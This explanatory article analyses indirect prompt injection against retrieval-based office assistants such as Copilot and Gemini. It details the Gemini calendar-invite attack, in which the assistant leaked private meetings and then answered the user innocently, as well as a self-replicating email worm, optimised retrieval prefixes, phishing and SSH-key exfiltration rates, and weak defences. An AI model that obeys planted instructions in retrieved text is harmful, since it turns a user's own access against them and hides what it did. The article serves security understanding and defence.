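# Retrieval-augmented generation as a route for prompt injection: how assistants read a user's own documents as trusted context

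## How an assistant answers from a user's own email and files

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. Software searches a document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot do this with a company's mail, files and calendars, and Google's Gemini does much the same with Gmail and Drive.

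This arrangement is vulnerable because other people write most of what is in a mailbox. Anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to the store by emailing them. If the search retrieves that text, the model reads it alongside the developer's instructions and the employee's question. If the text contains instructions, the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

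### What the model receives

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words and parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In symbols, the model computes P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ; θ), where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far and θ is the weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. The probabilities depend on nothing else, so anything true in the answer must come from the weights or the tokens, or be correct by chance.

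A model's weights are unlikely to contain an employer's expenses policy, which was probably never on the public web, and even less likely to contain an email from last Tuesday. A company could in principle train the model further on its own mail (fine-tuning). But it would have to train again whenever mail arrived, would struggle to remove a message that somebody later deleted, and would be giving the same model to people who have no right to read each other's mail. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security literature, attributes RAG's success to its low cost and its ability to keep up with new information.

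The context window is all the tokens the model can read when it produces an answer. It must contain everything particular to the request, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far (which the software sends again at each turn), the documents and the question. Context windows have become very long, but years of mail will often not fit, and processing a whole mailbox for every small question would be wasteful even if it did fit. The software therefore searches for relevant passages and adds only those. The model cannot check the mail server to find out who sent a passage, so it has no record of the sender's name unless the software writes it into the context window.

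### One request from mailbox to answer

Suppose an employee asks the assistant, "How do I claim travel expenses?" Three documents in the store bear on the question.

| Document | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| HR policy | The company's HR department | The official procedure, with the correct address for receipts |
| Email thread | A colleague | Practical advice from someone who has recently made a claim |
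| "Expenses guide" email | An outsider | Plausible general advice, one false claim and one instruction |

Most of the outsider's email is harmless, and some of it may be good advice, but two sentences are harmful. One is the false claim, which gives a wrong address for sending in receipts. The other is the instruction to add the subject lines of the user's latest emails to the answer.

In the indexing stage, before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of each item in the mailbox and shared folders and prepares it for search. It does the same for new items as they arrive, which is much of the attraction, since a policy that HR changed this morning can inform an answer this afternoon. The outsider's email can also enter the index this way, without the employee ever opening it.

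The HR policy may run to forty pages, with one page about travel, so the software cuts documents into chunks, which are passages it stores and retrieves as single units. Mu and colleagues describe chunk size as a compromise, because large chunks blur a passage's central point and small ones break up its meaning. Some systems overlap neighbouring chunks so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its surrounding text. The outsider's email is short enough to fit in one chunk, so the false address and the instruction stay with the sensible advice around them.

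An embedding model, separate from the one that will write the answer, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text. It is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "reimbursement for a train ticket" should get a list close to the one for "claim travel expenses", although the phrases share no words. The system stores each list in a vector database with a pointer to the original text.

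The same embedding model then converts the employee's question into a list of numbers, and the retriever returns the K chunks whose embeddings are most similar to it. This is called top-K retrieval. If K is three, the chunks could well be the travel page of the HR policy, the colleague's thread and the outsider's email. Mu and colleagues also describe a second pass, in which a reranking model compares the question with each candidate more closely before the system selects the final K.

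Products differ a good deal at this stage. According to the same survey, the mainstream approach is now hybrid search, which combines embeddings with ordinary full-text search. In newer "agentic" designs, the model can direct the search itself over several rounds. But all of these methods select text by its relevance to the question, so they can retrieve an email posing as an expenses guide when the user asks about expenses, regardless of who wrote it.

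To assemble the prompt, the software then fetches the original text of the three chunks and pastes it into a template. The context window starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. It might tell the model to answer from the supplied chunks and cite them. The chunks and the question follow. Role tags, which are special tokens or short runs of tokens, mark each part of the input as system, user, assistant or tool text. The outsider's two sentences are now a few hundred tokens away from the developer's instructions, and both are in plain English.

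The model may then give the correct procedure and ignore the odd email, or it may repeat the wrong address, add the subject lines, or do both.

The model can add subject lines to its answer only if they are already in the context window or it can fetch them with a search tool. Only the employee sees that answer, so nothing has left the company yet. Exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read, takes a further step. The wrong address needs no further step, because the employee will send the receipts there in good faith, along with the names and itineraries they contain.

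### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is the use of input text to make a model depart from what its developer or user wanted. In the direct form, the person typing to the model supplies that text. The standard example is a translation service in which the developer's prompt tells the model to translate the following text into French, and the software adds whatever the user has typed. If the user types an instruction to do something else, the model may follow the instruction instead of translating it. The model receives the developer's and user's sentences through the same channel, and nothing forces it to treat the user's sentence only as text to translate.

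In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page, a shared file or an email. Job applicants have tried a mild version, hiding white text on a white résumé page to get a better rating from screening software. The user is usually the victim of an indirect attack, whereas in direct injection the user types the instructions to attack the developer's system. Victims of an indirect attack may never learn that it happened, because they asked an ordinary question and the answer looks ordinary too.

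By this definition, the outsider's request for subject lines is an injection because it is an instruction, while the wrong address is just a false statement. Mu and colleagues similarly distinguish data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the store to cause a wrong or biased answer, from indirect attacks, in which external data carries something like a prompt injection. They write that a poisoned text must meet two conditions to work. The retriever must rank it among the top K for the target question, and the text must then mislead the model strongly enough to override what the model learned in training. The model learned nothing in training about an employer's address for receipts, so the second condition is presumably easier to meet here than for a question about world history.

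The distinction matters because a filter that removed every instruction would catch the request for subject lines but let the wrong address through.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, a group led from Facebook AI Research, introduced RAG in 2020 in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They focused on factual accuracy and connected a language model to an external memory, a copy of Wikipedia, that it could search when answering. Outsiders could not add passages to that copy while the system was running.

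In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported prompt injection to OpenAI under the name "command injection". That same month, a Twitter user publicly raised the possibility of a "prompt-injection attack" on services built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The programmer Simon Willison independently came up with the name "prompt injection" that September, and his posts popularized it. The term is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison distinguished prompt injection, which exploits the way an application mixes trusted and untrusted text, from jailbreaking, which tries to get past a model's own safeguards.

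Both examples from 2022 concern what users type. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues turned to third-party content in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, the first study of indirect injection in real applications. They showed working attacks on systems including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot built on GPT-4. By then, assistants were retrieving text from the open web instead of a fixed copy of an encyclopedia, and they would soon retrieve it from users' inboxes too.

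### How many people use such assistants

Microsoft publishes the most figures, though they need careful reading. Microsoft (2026) told investors on 29 July that it had over 30 million paid seats (one-person licences) for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Directions on Microsoft (2026) put this at roughly seven per cent of Microsoft 365's commercial base of more than 450 million, and noted that Copilot had 20 million seats a quarter earlier. The commercial base had grown to 470 million paid seats by the end of October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). One large customer, NHS England, is rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff.

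Not everyone with a paid seat uses it, though. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* reports on an internal memo to Microsoft's Copilot team that became public in early July. According to the memo, fewer than 4.5 per cent of 450 million commercial seats had a paid Copilot licence, and only 20 to 30 per cent of those who paid used it in a given week, which works out at four to six million people. On the July call, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described average weekly engagement as on par with Outlook and Teams. He gave no figure, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the memo unless he meant engagement among people who already use Copilot.

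Use has grown since. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported in late October that daily users were up by nearly half from the previous quarter and more than fivefold from a year earlier, although Microsoft gave no new user total. If the memo's share of active users held for July's 30 million seats, and weekly use then grew at the same rate as daily use, there would now be between nine and fourteen million weekly users. That is a guess based on percentages, but it is probably closer to the actual number than either 30 million or the memo's figure.

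Shah (2026), in *Gmail merges with Gemini 3, adding AI summaries and drafting tools*, reported that only subscribers to Google's paid AI Pro and Ultra plans could ask questions about their inbox, with the rollout beginning in the United States and in English. The number of people with access was therefore smaller than the 3 billion Gmail users cited in January by Lokmat Times' *Google introduces new Gemini-powered AI experiences in Gmail* (2026). Users on the free plan got summaries of long threads. To write these, a model also reads text from outsiders, but it doesn't search the mailbox first. In June, Dent (2026), in *You can now use Ask Gemini in Drive*, reported that subscribers could also have Gemini search their Gmail from within Drive.

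Employees also connect assistants to their work accounts on their own initiative. Barndoor AI's *Barndoor.ai Finds That 50% of Knowledge Workers Are Giving Unsanctioned AI Access* (2026) reports that half of the workers surveyed had given an AI tool access to work applications, most often email and calendar. The percentage deserves little weight because Barndoor commissioned the survey and sells software for controlling such access, but the finding that email and calendar were the most common is easier to believe.

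Assistants are also starting to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In June 2026, Microsoft announced general availability of Cowork, a part of Copilot that carries out multi-step tasks using a customer's work data. An instruction that gets into such a tool's context window can lead to an action on the employee's account, whereas the older chat assistant could only have written a bad answer.

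## How an outsider's text gets into the documents the assistant retrieves

The outsider's expenses email can affect an answer only if it enters the store that the assistant searches and the retriever then ranks it above nearly everything else there. The outsider can get it into the store just by sending it. Getting it retrieved is harder, and many early studies of indirect prompt injection skipped that step by putting the malicious text straight into the model's context window.

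### Who can write to the store

Read access is permission to see an item, and write access is permission to add or change one. Employees have read access to their whole mailbox, and everyone who can email them has limited write access, since a sender can add mail but can't change or delete what is already there. Calendars work similarly, because an invitation from outside the company can appear as an entry whose title and description the sender wrote. Clients and contractors may also have write access to shared folders.

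Microsoft's documentation for Copilot's search index lists the user's mailbox as supported content, along with Word, PowerPoint, PDF and OneNote files. The index also covers documents that mention the user or that the user comments on or shares. A file that somebody shares through a company-wide link enters a user's index only after the user opens the link. This gives a little protection that email lacks, because an email enters the index once it arrives, without any action by the user.

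Outsiders can add text to the documents that customer-facing chatbots retrieve in other ways. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who writes to the knowledge base through legitimate channels, such as product reviews, support tickets and web pages that the system indexes. A single poisoned document can then reach every user whose question retrieves it. An email to one employee reaches only that employee's assistant, at least at first, but a file in a folder shared by a whole department can reach many users, as in the chatbot case.

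### Permission to read, and the confused deputy

Microsoft states that Copilot's search step only reaches content that the current user is authorized to access. An older version of its privacy documentation specifies "at least view permissions". This check stops the assistant from using one employee's salary letter to answer another employee's question.

But the check covers only whether the reader is allowed to see an item, and the outsider's email passes because employees are entitled to read their own mail. Microsoft's page describes no check on who wrote an item. Ordinary mailbox search has no such check either, but this does little harm because the person reading the results can see that a stranger sent the expenses guide, and the search software never acts on the guide's contents. An assistant, however, reads the results on the person's behalf and may act on them.

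Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad rights that a party with few rights tricks into using them. Suppose a company's print server can open every file on the network. A clerk who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it, and the server does. The clerk didn't have to break into anything, because the server used its own rights to carry out the clerk's request. The fix is to make the server check the clerk's rights before it prints.

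An assistant has the employee's access to mail, files and calendar, while an outsider can only send the employee a message. If the model follows the outsider's instruction, it uses the employee's access for the outsider's purpose, and the resulting request looks to the mail server like any other from the employee's account.

The print server's repair is hard to apply to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that these models are "inherently confusable" deputies. The print server can identify which user sent each request. But a model's request to create an event or send an email comes out of a context window that mixes text from several people, and the model does not reliably keep their instructions apart, so the software has no single requester whose rights it could look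 up. David C therefore advises developers to plan for the worst case, in which an attacker can do anything that direct access to the assistant's tools would allow.

He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool that the company would not let the stranger use. The rule only works if the system still tracks whose text the model is reading.

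### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini that started with an ordinary calendar invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that Gemini answers questions about a user's schedule by reading each event's data, including its title, time, attendees and description. Miggo's researchers wrote a plain-language instruction in the description field and sent the invitation to their target.

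Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a routine question about their schedule. Android Authority gives the example "Am I free on Saturday?" To answer, Gemini read the calendar entries, including the malicious one, and followed the instruction in it. It summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, then created a new calendar event and wrote the summary in its description. Then it gave the user a harmless reply, so the user had no reason to suspect it had done more than check the calendar.

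The data leaked through the new event. According to the Miggo report that The Hacker News quotes, the attacker could see the event in many enterprise calendar configurations and so read the summary. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says "some" configurations, and SecurityWeek does not mention this condition. Under stricter sharing settings, Gemini would still have written the summary, but the attacker could not have read it.

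This is a pure example of a confused deputy. The user was allowed to read the meetings and create events, so Gemini could do both when acting for the user. The attacker was not allowed to read the meetings, but never needed to request them from the calendar directly.

Google already ran a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that it missed this one because the instructions looked innocuous. In a sense they were, since users often ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. The request was illegitimate because an outsider had written it, which a detector cannot determine from the wording alone.

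Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it. Its confirmation is the best evidence that the attack worked, since Miggo sells security and the press reports describe a demonstration without giving a success rate. In August 2025, another security company, SafeBreach, had reported a similar attack on Gemini through calendar invitations, and Miggo's attack got past defences that Google had added since. According to SiliconANGLE, Miggo concluded that defenders need systems that "track data provenance" instead of blocking keywords.

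### How the sender's name gets lost

Provenance is the record of who wrote a text and how it reached the system. A mail server stores much of this for each message, including the sender's address and the time of arrival. Whether any of it reaches the model depends on how developers built the index and the prompt.

Indexing can drop it at several points. The software that extracts text may keep the body of an email and discard the header with the sender's address. If it keeps the header as part of the text, chunking will usually leave it attached to the first chunk, and the later chunks of a long email will have no name on them. The embedding then represents whatever words the chunk contains. Two chunks with identical wording get identical embeddings, even if HR wrote one and a stranger wrote the other. Developers can store the sender in a separate field next to the embedding, but the model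 learns of it only if the software later copies that field into the prompt. (Labels of this sort are also a possible defence, which the section on controls outside the model takes up.)

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, built an email assistant that pastes retrieved messages into its prompt one after another. The prompt introduces them as emails "from my email application", with no separate field for the sender and no indication of which ones to trust. The messages do all belong to the user, but this description is misleading about who wrote them.

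Even a sender field that survives can mislead, because it records who sent a message, not who wrote the text. If a colleague forwards the outsider's expenses guide, it becomes internal mail. If somebody pastes it into a shared document, the document's history attributes the text to that person. The event that Gemini created in Miggo's test belonged to the user's account, although the attacker had dictated its contents.

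Cohen and colleagues studied what happens when an assistant's output enters the next person's store. They wrote an email that instructs the model to add private details from the other retrieved emails to whatever it is drafting, and to copy the instruction into the draft. When the user sends the draft, the instruction enters the recipient's mailbox under the name of someone they know, and the recipient's assistant may retrieve it too. The researchers tested this on the mail of 20 employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset, with 100 emails per person plus the planted one. When the assistant put 20 emails into the context window, retrieval, leaking and copying all succeeded about 20 per cent of the time for replies and for drafts that the model expanded. Twenty emails is about a fifth of each mailbox, so the planted one did not have to rank high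 to be retrieved. In a separate test that assumed retrieval, the instruction still copied itself and leaked data more than 90 per cent of the time until about the eleventh person in the chain, after which the success rate declined. The researchers ran these tests in the laboratory on a system they had written themselves, and a user who read the draft before sending it could have noticed the odd additions.

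### How the retriever chooses

In Miggo's attack, Gemini routinely loaded the relevant calendar entries to answer a question about the schedule, so the invitation did not have to outrank other text to be retrieved. For a question about travel expenses, however, the retriever returns only K chunks from a mailbox that may contain thousands.

To compare a question with a chunk, most embedding-based systems use cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v it is

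sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the two directions. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

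Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the selection works. Suppose the question about travel expenses has the embedding (1, 0) and K is 2. Suppose also that the outsider's first draft contained only the two harmful sentences, without the general advice around them.

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| HR policy | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.90 |
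| Colleague's thread | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 |
| Planted email, first draft | (0.30, 0.95) | 0.30 |
| Planted email, reworded to match the topic | (0.85, 0.53) | 0.85 |

All four embeddings have a length of almost exactly 1, so each similarity is the first number in the list. The first draft scores 0.30 and comes third, behind the HR policy and the colleague's thread. The retriever returns only those two, so the planted text never reaches the model.

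The outsider then adds the general advice about claiming expenses. The email still contains the harmful sentences, but most of it is now about the topic of the question, which raises its similarity to 0.85 and moves it to second place. The colleague's thread drops to third and out of the context window, so the employee gets the outsider's text and loses the honest advice that might have contradicted it.

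In general, a planted text p gets into the top K for a question q when

sim(E(q), E(p)) > s_K

where E is the embedding model and s_K is the similarity of the K-th best chunk already in the store. In the example, s₂ is 0.80. An attacker who can't see the mailbox doesn't know this threshold, and can only try to get as far above it as possible.

An attacker can make retrieval more likely just by choosing the right topic. Cohen and colleagues tried different openings for their planted email. One about Enron, taken from Wikipedia, got the email retrieved 77 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for general greetings. But in that test the assistant retrieved 70 per cent of the mailbox, which no product would do. An attacker can also write one long email that covers many topics, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Copilot discussed below.

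### A short prefix that gets text retrieved

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the retrieval step on its own. They used 11 public collections for testing search engines, covering fields such as finance, medicine and fact checking. The collections ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

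Without any adaptation, the malicious text was never retrieved from any collection. However, it was an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything, which had nothing to do with the questions. The result shows that an attacker has to do something to get such text retrieved, but it provides little evidence about text that is relevant to a user's question, such as an email about expenses.

The researchers then split the planted text into two parts. One part contains the instruction, and the other is a short prefix whose only job is to get the whole text retrieved. Putting the user's question at the front is the obvious choice of prefix, and earlier work had done that, including PoisonedRAG, a study of planted falsehoods. It helped in some collections but got the text into the top five only about 20 per cent of the time in the hardest one. Chang and colleagues instead used software to search for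 a prefix x that makes

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ‖ a))

as large as possible. Here a is the malicious instruction, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The prefix is judged purely by how close it brings the combined text to the question in the embedding model's terms, so it need not make sense to a person. A few tokens can have a large effect because embedding models often pool the contributions of all the tokens in a text into a single list of numbers, and some tokens pull that list strongly towards the question.

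In seven of the 11 collections, prefixes of five to ten tokens put the malicious text in the top five results almost every time. In two harder collections, prefixes of about 15 tokens typically did so more than 80 per cent of the time, and sometimes more than 90. The abstract therefore slightly overstates the results when it claims near-100 per cent retrieval across 11 benchmarks. Its mention of eight embedding models is also a little generous, because the paper compared the models on only one collection, of financial questions. The attack worked almost perfectly on all eight there, and newer and larger models were no safer than older ones.

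The search only requires submitting texts to the embedding model and getting embeddings back, a service that OpenAI and others sell, so an attacker doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. It took up to 150,000 requests and cost $0.21 per target question with OpenAI's smaller embedding model, or $0.76 with the most expensive model tested.

The size of a collection made no visible difference. Success depended on the threshold s_K, the similarity between the question and the fifth-most-relevant genuine document. Every attack succeeded in a collection where s_K averaged 0.64. In the largest collection, s_K averaged 0.75 for the questions on which the attack succeeded and could reach 0.82 where it failed. This suggests that an email planted in a mailbox is most likely to be retrieved for subjects about which the employee has received little. For example, it is more likely to be retrieved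 for a question about expenses if HR published the policy only on a website that the assistant doesn't search.

### Tests on an email assistant

Chang and colleagues also tested the attack's effects on assistants they had set up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its smaller version. The assistants searched the mail of one Enron user. Another model wrote ten questions that this user might ask often, and the researchers planted one malicious email for each question. They ran every test five times.

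They compared several versions of the attack. In one, they placed the malicious text directly in the context window, as earlier studies had done. In another, they put the user's question in front of the malicious text and relied on the retriever to return it. Their strongest version put the optimised prefix before the question and the malicious text. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4o, the share of attempts in which the injected text achieved the attacker's goal.

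| Attacker's goal | Text already in context | Question in front | Prefix and question in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate the answer | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| Put a phishing link in an email the assistant sends | 77% | 38% | 84% |
| Email all the user's contacts with a phishing link | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| Run code that leaks login keys, one agent | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Run code that leaks login keys, several agents | 58% | 56% | 80% |

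The paper's best-known claim, based on the last row, is that a single email led GPT-4o to leak SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other computers) in over 80 per cent of trials. But the rate in the results is exactly 80 per cent, and 72 per cent for the prefix without the question.

In the two rows on login keys, GPT-4o almost always refused to run the code when one agent did everything, but refused much less often when a coordinating agent divided the work among specialised agents. One of these agents read the mail and another ran programs. The researchers suggest that the agent running programs got the code from what looked like a trusted teammate and never saw the email it came from. If so, the code's provenance was lost again, this time inside the assistant.

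The table shows a smaller advantage for the prefix than the benchmark results do. Simply putting the question in front got the malicious email into the top five every time in four of the five tests, and 56 per cent of the time in the phishing-link test. A single mailbox probably contains fewer close matches for a given question than a large public collection does, so a cruder method can work. For a company, this is a bigger problem than the effectiveness of the prefix, because anybody can write an email that contains a likely question.

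The main difficulty these tests left out is that a real attacker would have to guess the user's question, which the researchers knew in advance. An outsider could easily guess "How do I claim travel expenses?" but not a question about a particular client. The assistant may also reword the question before searching. The agents in these tests often did so, and the optimised text still reached the top five nearly every time.

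The attacker must also guess the embedding model. A prefix made for one small open model got the text retrieved only 10 per cent of the time when tested on OpenAI's model, though prefixes made for OpenAI's model had an average retrieval rate of 74 per cent across the models tested.

Chang and colleagues also did not test hybrid search or reranking, which they acknowledge might reduce the attack's success. This is a large gap because Microsoft describes Copilot's index as both lexical and semantic, which makes its search hybrid. Microsoft also describes ranking that draws on a user's close network of colleagues, which could rank a stranger's email lower. Hybrid search is likely to weaken an attack that uses a string of odd tokens more than one that uses a well-written expenses guide, because the guide would still match on both words and meaning.

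An answering model newer than GPT-4o might refuse more of these instructions, but that would not affect retrieval, which happens before the model reads anything.

### Defences at the retrieval stage

Chang and colleagues tested three defences meant to keep planted text out of the results. None stopped an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence.

One defence was to paraphrase the user's question before searching, so that a text optimised for the original wording would match less well. This lowered the text's retrieval rate by less than 10 per cent in most collections, and the loss disappeared when the researchers optimised the text for several wordings at once. The small drop also means that an attacker who guesses the subject of a question correctly can be somewhat wrong about its phrasing.

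A second defence measured perplexity, which is how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Optimised prefixes tend to be strange strings of words, and the malicious texts had higher perplexity than normal documents. But a simple change to the planted text brought its perplexity below that of the genuine documents without making the attack less effective. A filter strict enough to catch the changed texts would have removed normal mail first.

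The third defence hid random tokens in each document to try to destroy the prefix. It had almost no effect, since a few surviving tokens were usually enough for the prefix to work. Picking out the right tokens to hide would also be hard, because they can be ordinary words. In the collection of financial questions, the most common token in the prefixes was "business".

All three defences are fairly simple, and the people who tested them also designed the attack, so the results don't rule out a better filter. But each defence looks for signs of optimisation, and the outsider's reworded expenses guide has none. The guide is an email about expenses, so the retriever correctly treats it as relevant to a question about expenses.

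Cohen and colleagues considered some broader measures without testing them. A minimum similarity score would keep out documents with little bearing on the question, but they consider it only a partial defence against self-replicating emails and no defence against poisoned documents, which attackers write to be similar. Restricting the store to text from trusted authors would stop both. For a mailbox, that means indexing the mail the user has written and leaving out mail from untrusted senders, much of which is genuine and useful. A company could relax this rule by admitting mail from its own staff, but the assistant still couldn't retrieve anything clients or suppliers had written unless a colleague had forwarded it. A colleague could also forward the outsider's expenses guide, which would then enter the store.

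## How retrieved text, system prompt and question become one sequence of tokens

A simple prompt template for the expenses assistant could look like this, with the slots in braces:

```
{system prompt}
Passages from the user's mail and files:
{chunk 1}
{chunk 2}
{chunk 3}
Question:
{question}
```

The developer writes the system prompt and the fixed lines in advance, and the software fills the other slots for each request. At this point the software still has a record of which text fills which slot, and it could look up who sent each email.

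A tokenizer, which is a program that splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, then converts everything into one long list of numbers. Here is the list in words instead of numbers, with one word per token for simplicity and the role tags in italics:

> *system message opens* · Answer · from · the · passages · . · Add · a · citation · to · each · claim · . · *message ends* · *user message opens* · Passages · from · … · Add · the · subject · lines · … · Question · : · How · do · I · claim · travel · expenses · ? · *message ends* · *assistant message opens*

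The developer wrote the first "Add" and the outsider wrote the second. The list ends with a tag that opens the assistant's message, so the most probable next tokens are the beginning of an answer.

### Role tags and where vendors put retrieved text

OpenAI publishes the format for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. In that format, token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the message's header from its content, and 200007 ends the message. These tokens are reserved, so ordinary text should never produce them. The header names one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer message contains what most people call the system prompt, while the system message contains details such as the current date. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritize the roles in that order, with tool messages last.

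The application chooses the role, and the role's name may not show who wrote the text. In a specification for its models' behavior, OpenAI (2024) described the user role as intended for input from end users, or as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A user tag may therefore precede text that the user has never seen.

Vendors now advise developers to keep retrieved text out of the most privileged messages. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that untrusted text in a developer message gives attackers the most control, because developer messages take precedence. It recommends passing such text through user messages. Anthropic's *Search results*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, says retrieved passages can go in a tool result or directly in a user message. In the developer's request, a tool result is also part of a message with the user role.

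Researchers, at least, have also put documents in the system message. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft paper discussed below, does this in its example summarisation prompts.

In the expenses template, the outsider's email and the employee's question share a user message, so the role tag can't help the model tell them apart. A tool message would give the email a separate tag. OpenAI's advice to use user messages keeps attackers' text out of the highest-priority messages, but a tool message seems better for retrieved email because OpenAI ranks tool messages below user messages.

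Anthropic also requires each search result to have a source and a title, which could give the model some information about where the text came from. But the developer decides what to put in these fields, and the source can be any consistent string. The obvious title for an email is its subject line, which the sender wrote.

### Identical tokens give identical probabilities

The function that the model computes, P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ; θ), takes only the tokens and the weights θ. Authorship is not one of its arguments. Take two prompts, x and y, that different people wrote. If xᵢ = yᵢ at every position i, then for every possible next token t

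P(t | x₁, …, xₙ; θ) = P(t | y₁, …, yₙ; θ)

The two answers may still differ, because the software usually picks each token at random according to these probabilities. But the chance that the model follows an instruction in the prompt must be the same in both cases.

Suppose the employee keeps a note in her files asking the assistant to add the subject lines of her latest emails to its answers, because she likes the reminder. An outsider then emails her the same words. If the software inserts only the body text, and would put either one in the same place in the prompt, the prompt containing the note is identical to the one containing the email. The employee wants the model to follow her note and ignore the email, but no model can do both. Training can't separate the two cases, because any change to the parameters θ affects both equally. The model can follow the request in both cases, or ignore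 it in both, which is safe but loses the reminder.

The model can treat the note and the email differently only if their tokens differ. Role tags can provide that difference, for example if the software puts the note in the system message and the email in a tool message. The function may then return different probabilities for the two prompts, but for some weights θ the tags have no effect, and a model trained without them would not have learned to use them correctly. How much the tags affect trained models' outputs is an empirical question, which the next section takes up.

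Real prompts are rarely identical in this way. An outsider may write differently from HR, and a request for subject lines is odd in an expenses guide, so a model can often guess that something is wrong. However, the attacker chooses the style and content on which the model would base that guess. The argument establishes a limit on what any model can do when the tokens are the same, not how often attacks succeed when they differ.

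### One word in the first layer

The model first looks up an embedding for each token in a table E, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. These token embeddings are separate from the text embeddings that the retriever uses. If the token "Add" is number 500 in the vocabulary, its embedding is row 500 of E. The lookup uses only the token's number, so the developer's "Add" and the outsider's "Add" both start out as row 500.

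OpenAI's documentation, for example, lists the token numbers of a model's reply to the question "What is 2 + 2?". The digit 2 appears in both the model's reasoning and its final answer, and it is token 17 each time, even though the two parts have different labels.

The two "Add"s can become different in later layers, where a mechanism called attention lets each position take in information from earlier positions, including the role tags. The model also receives information about each token's position, but this doesn't identify who wrote it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model must learn during training to infer from context whether to execute a token or merely process it. That context includes the role tag, but it also includes the words next to the outsider's "Add", which read like an instruction.

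Zverev and colleagues propose giving data tokens different embeddings from the start, an idea that the section on training and redesigning models takes up.

### What removing forged tags achieves

Since role tags are tokens too, an attacker can try to write them. Suppose the outsider's email contains the characters that developers use to mark the end of a user message and the start of a system message. A poorly configured tokenizer would convert them into the reserved numbers, and the rest of the email would become part of a system message. The software would have produced the same tokens if the developer had written that message, so the model could not distinguish the two cases.

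Software can prevent this by deleting such characters from documents or converting them into ordinary tokens, so that the reserved numbers come only from the template. This protection is reliable because a conventional program enforces it, whatever the model does.

But it has no effect on ordinary words. The outsider can write that the message comes from the IT department, that HR has approved it, or that the assistant's instructions changed this morning, all without using a reserved token. The fixed lines in the expenses template are also ordinary text. If the email contained its own line reading "Question:", the prompt would have two such lines, and only their position and content would show which one was the employee's.

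### Why databases could solve this problem

Stripping reserved tokens resembles the standard defence against SQL injection, but gives only part of the protection. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types, say a surname, straight into a database command. With a parameterised query, the website instead sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database parses the command without using the surname, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a surname, even if it is a valid command to delete every customer record.

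According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In his post for the Centre, David C argues that this comparison has become dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect an equally complete fix. A database engine can enforce the difference between instructions and data, he writes, because an instruction is something the engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query. Some ARM processors enforce a similar difference in memory by tagging each area with its purpose. A language model has no such distinction to enforce because it only predicts the next token.

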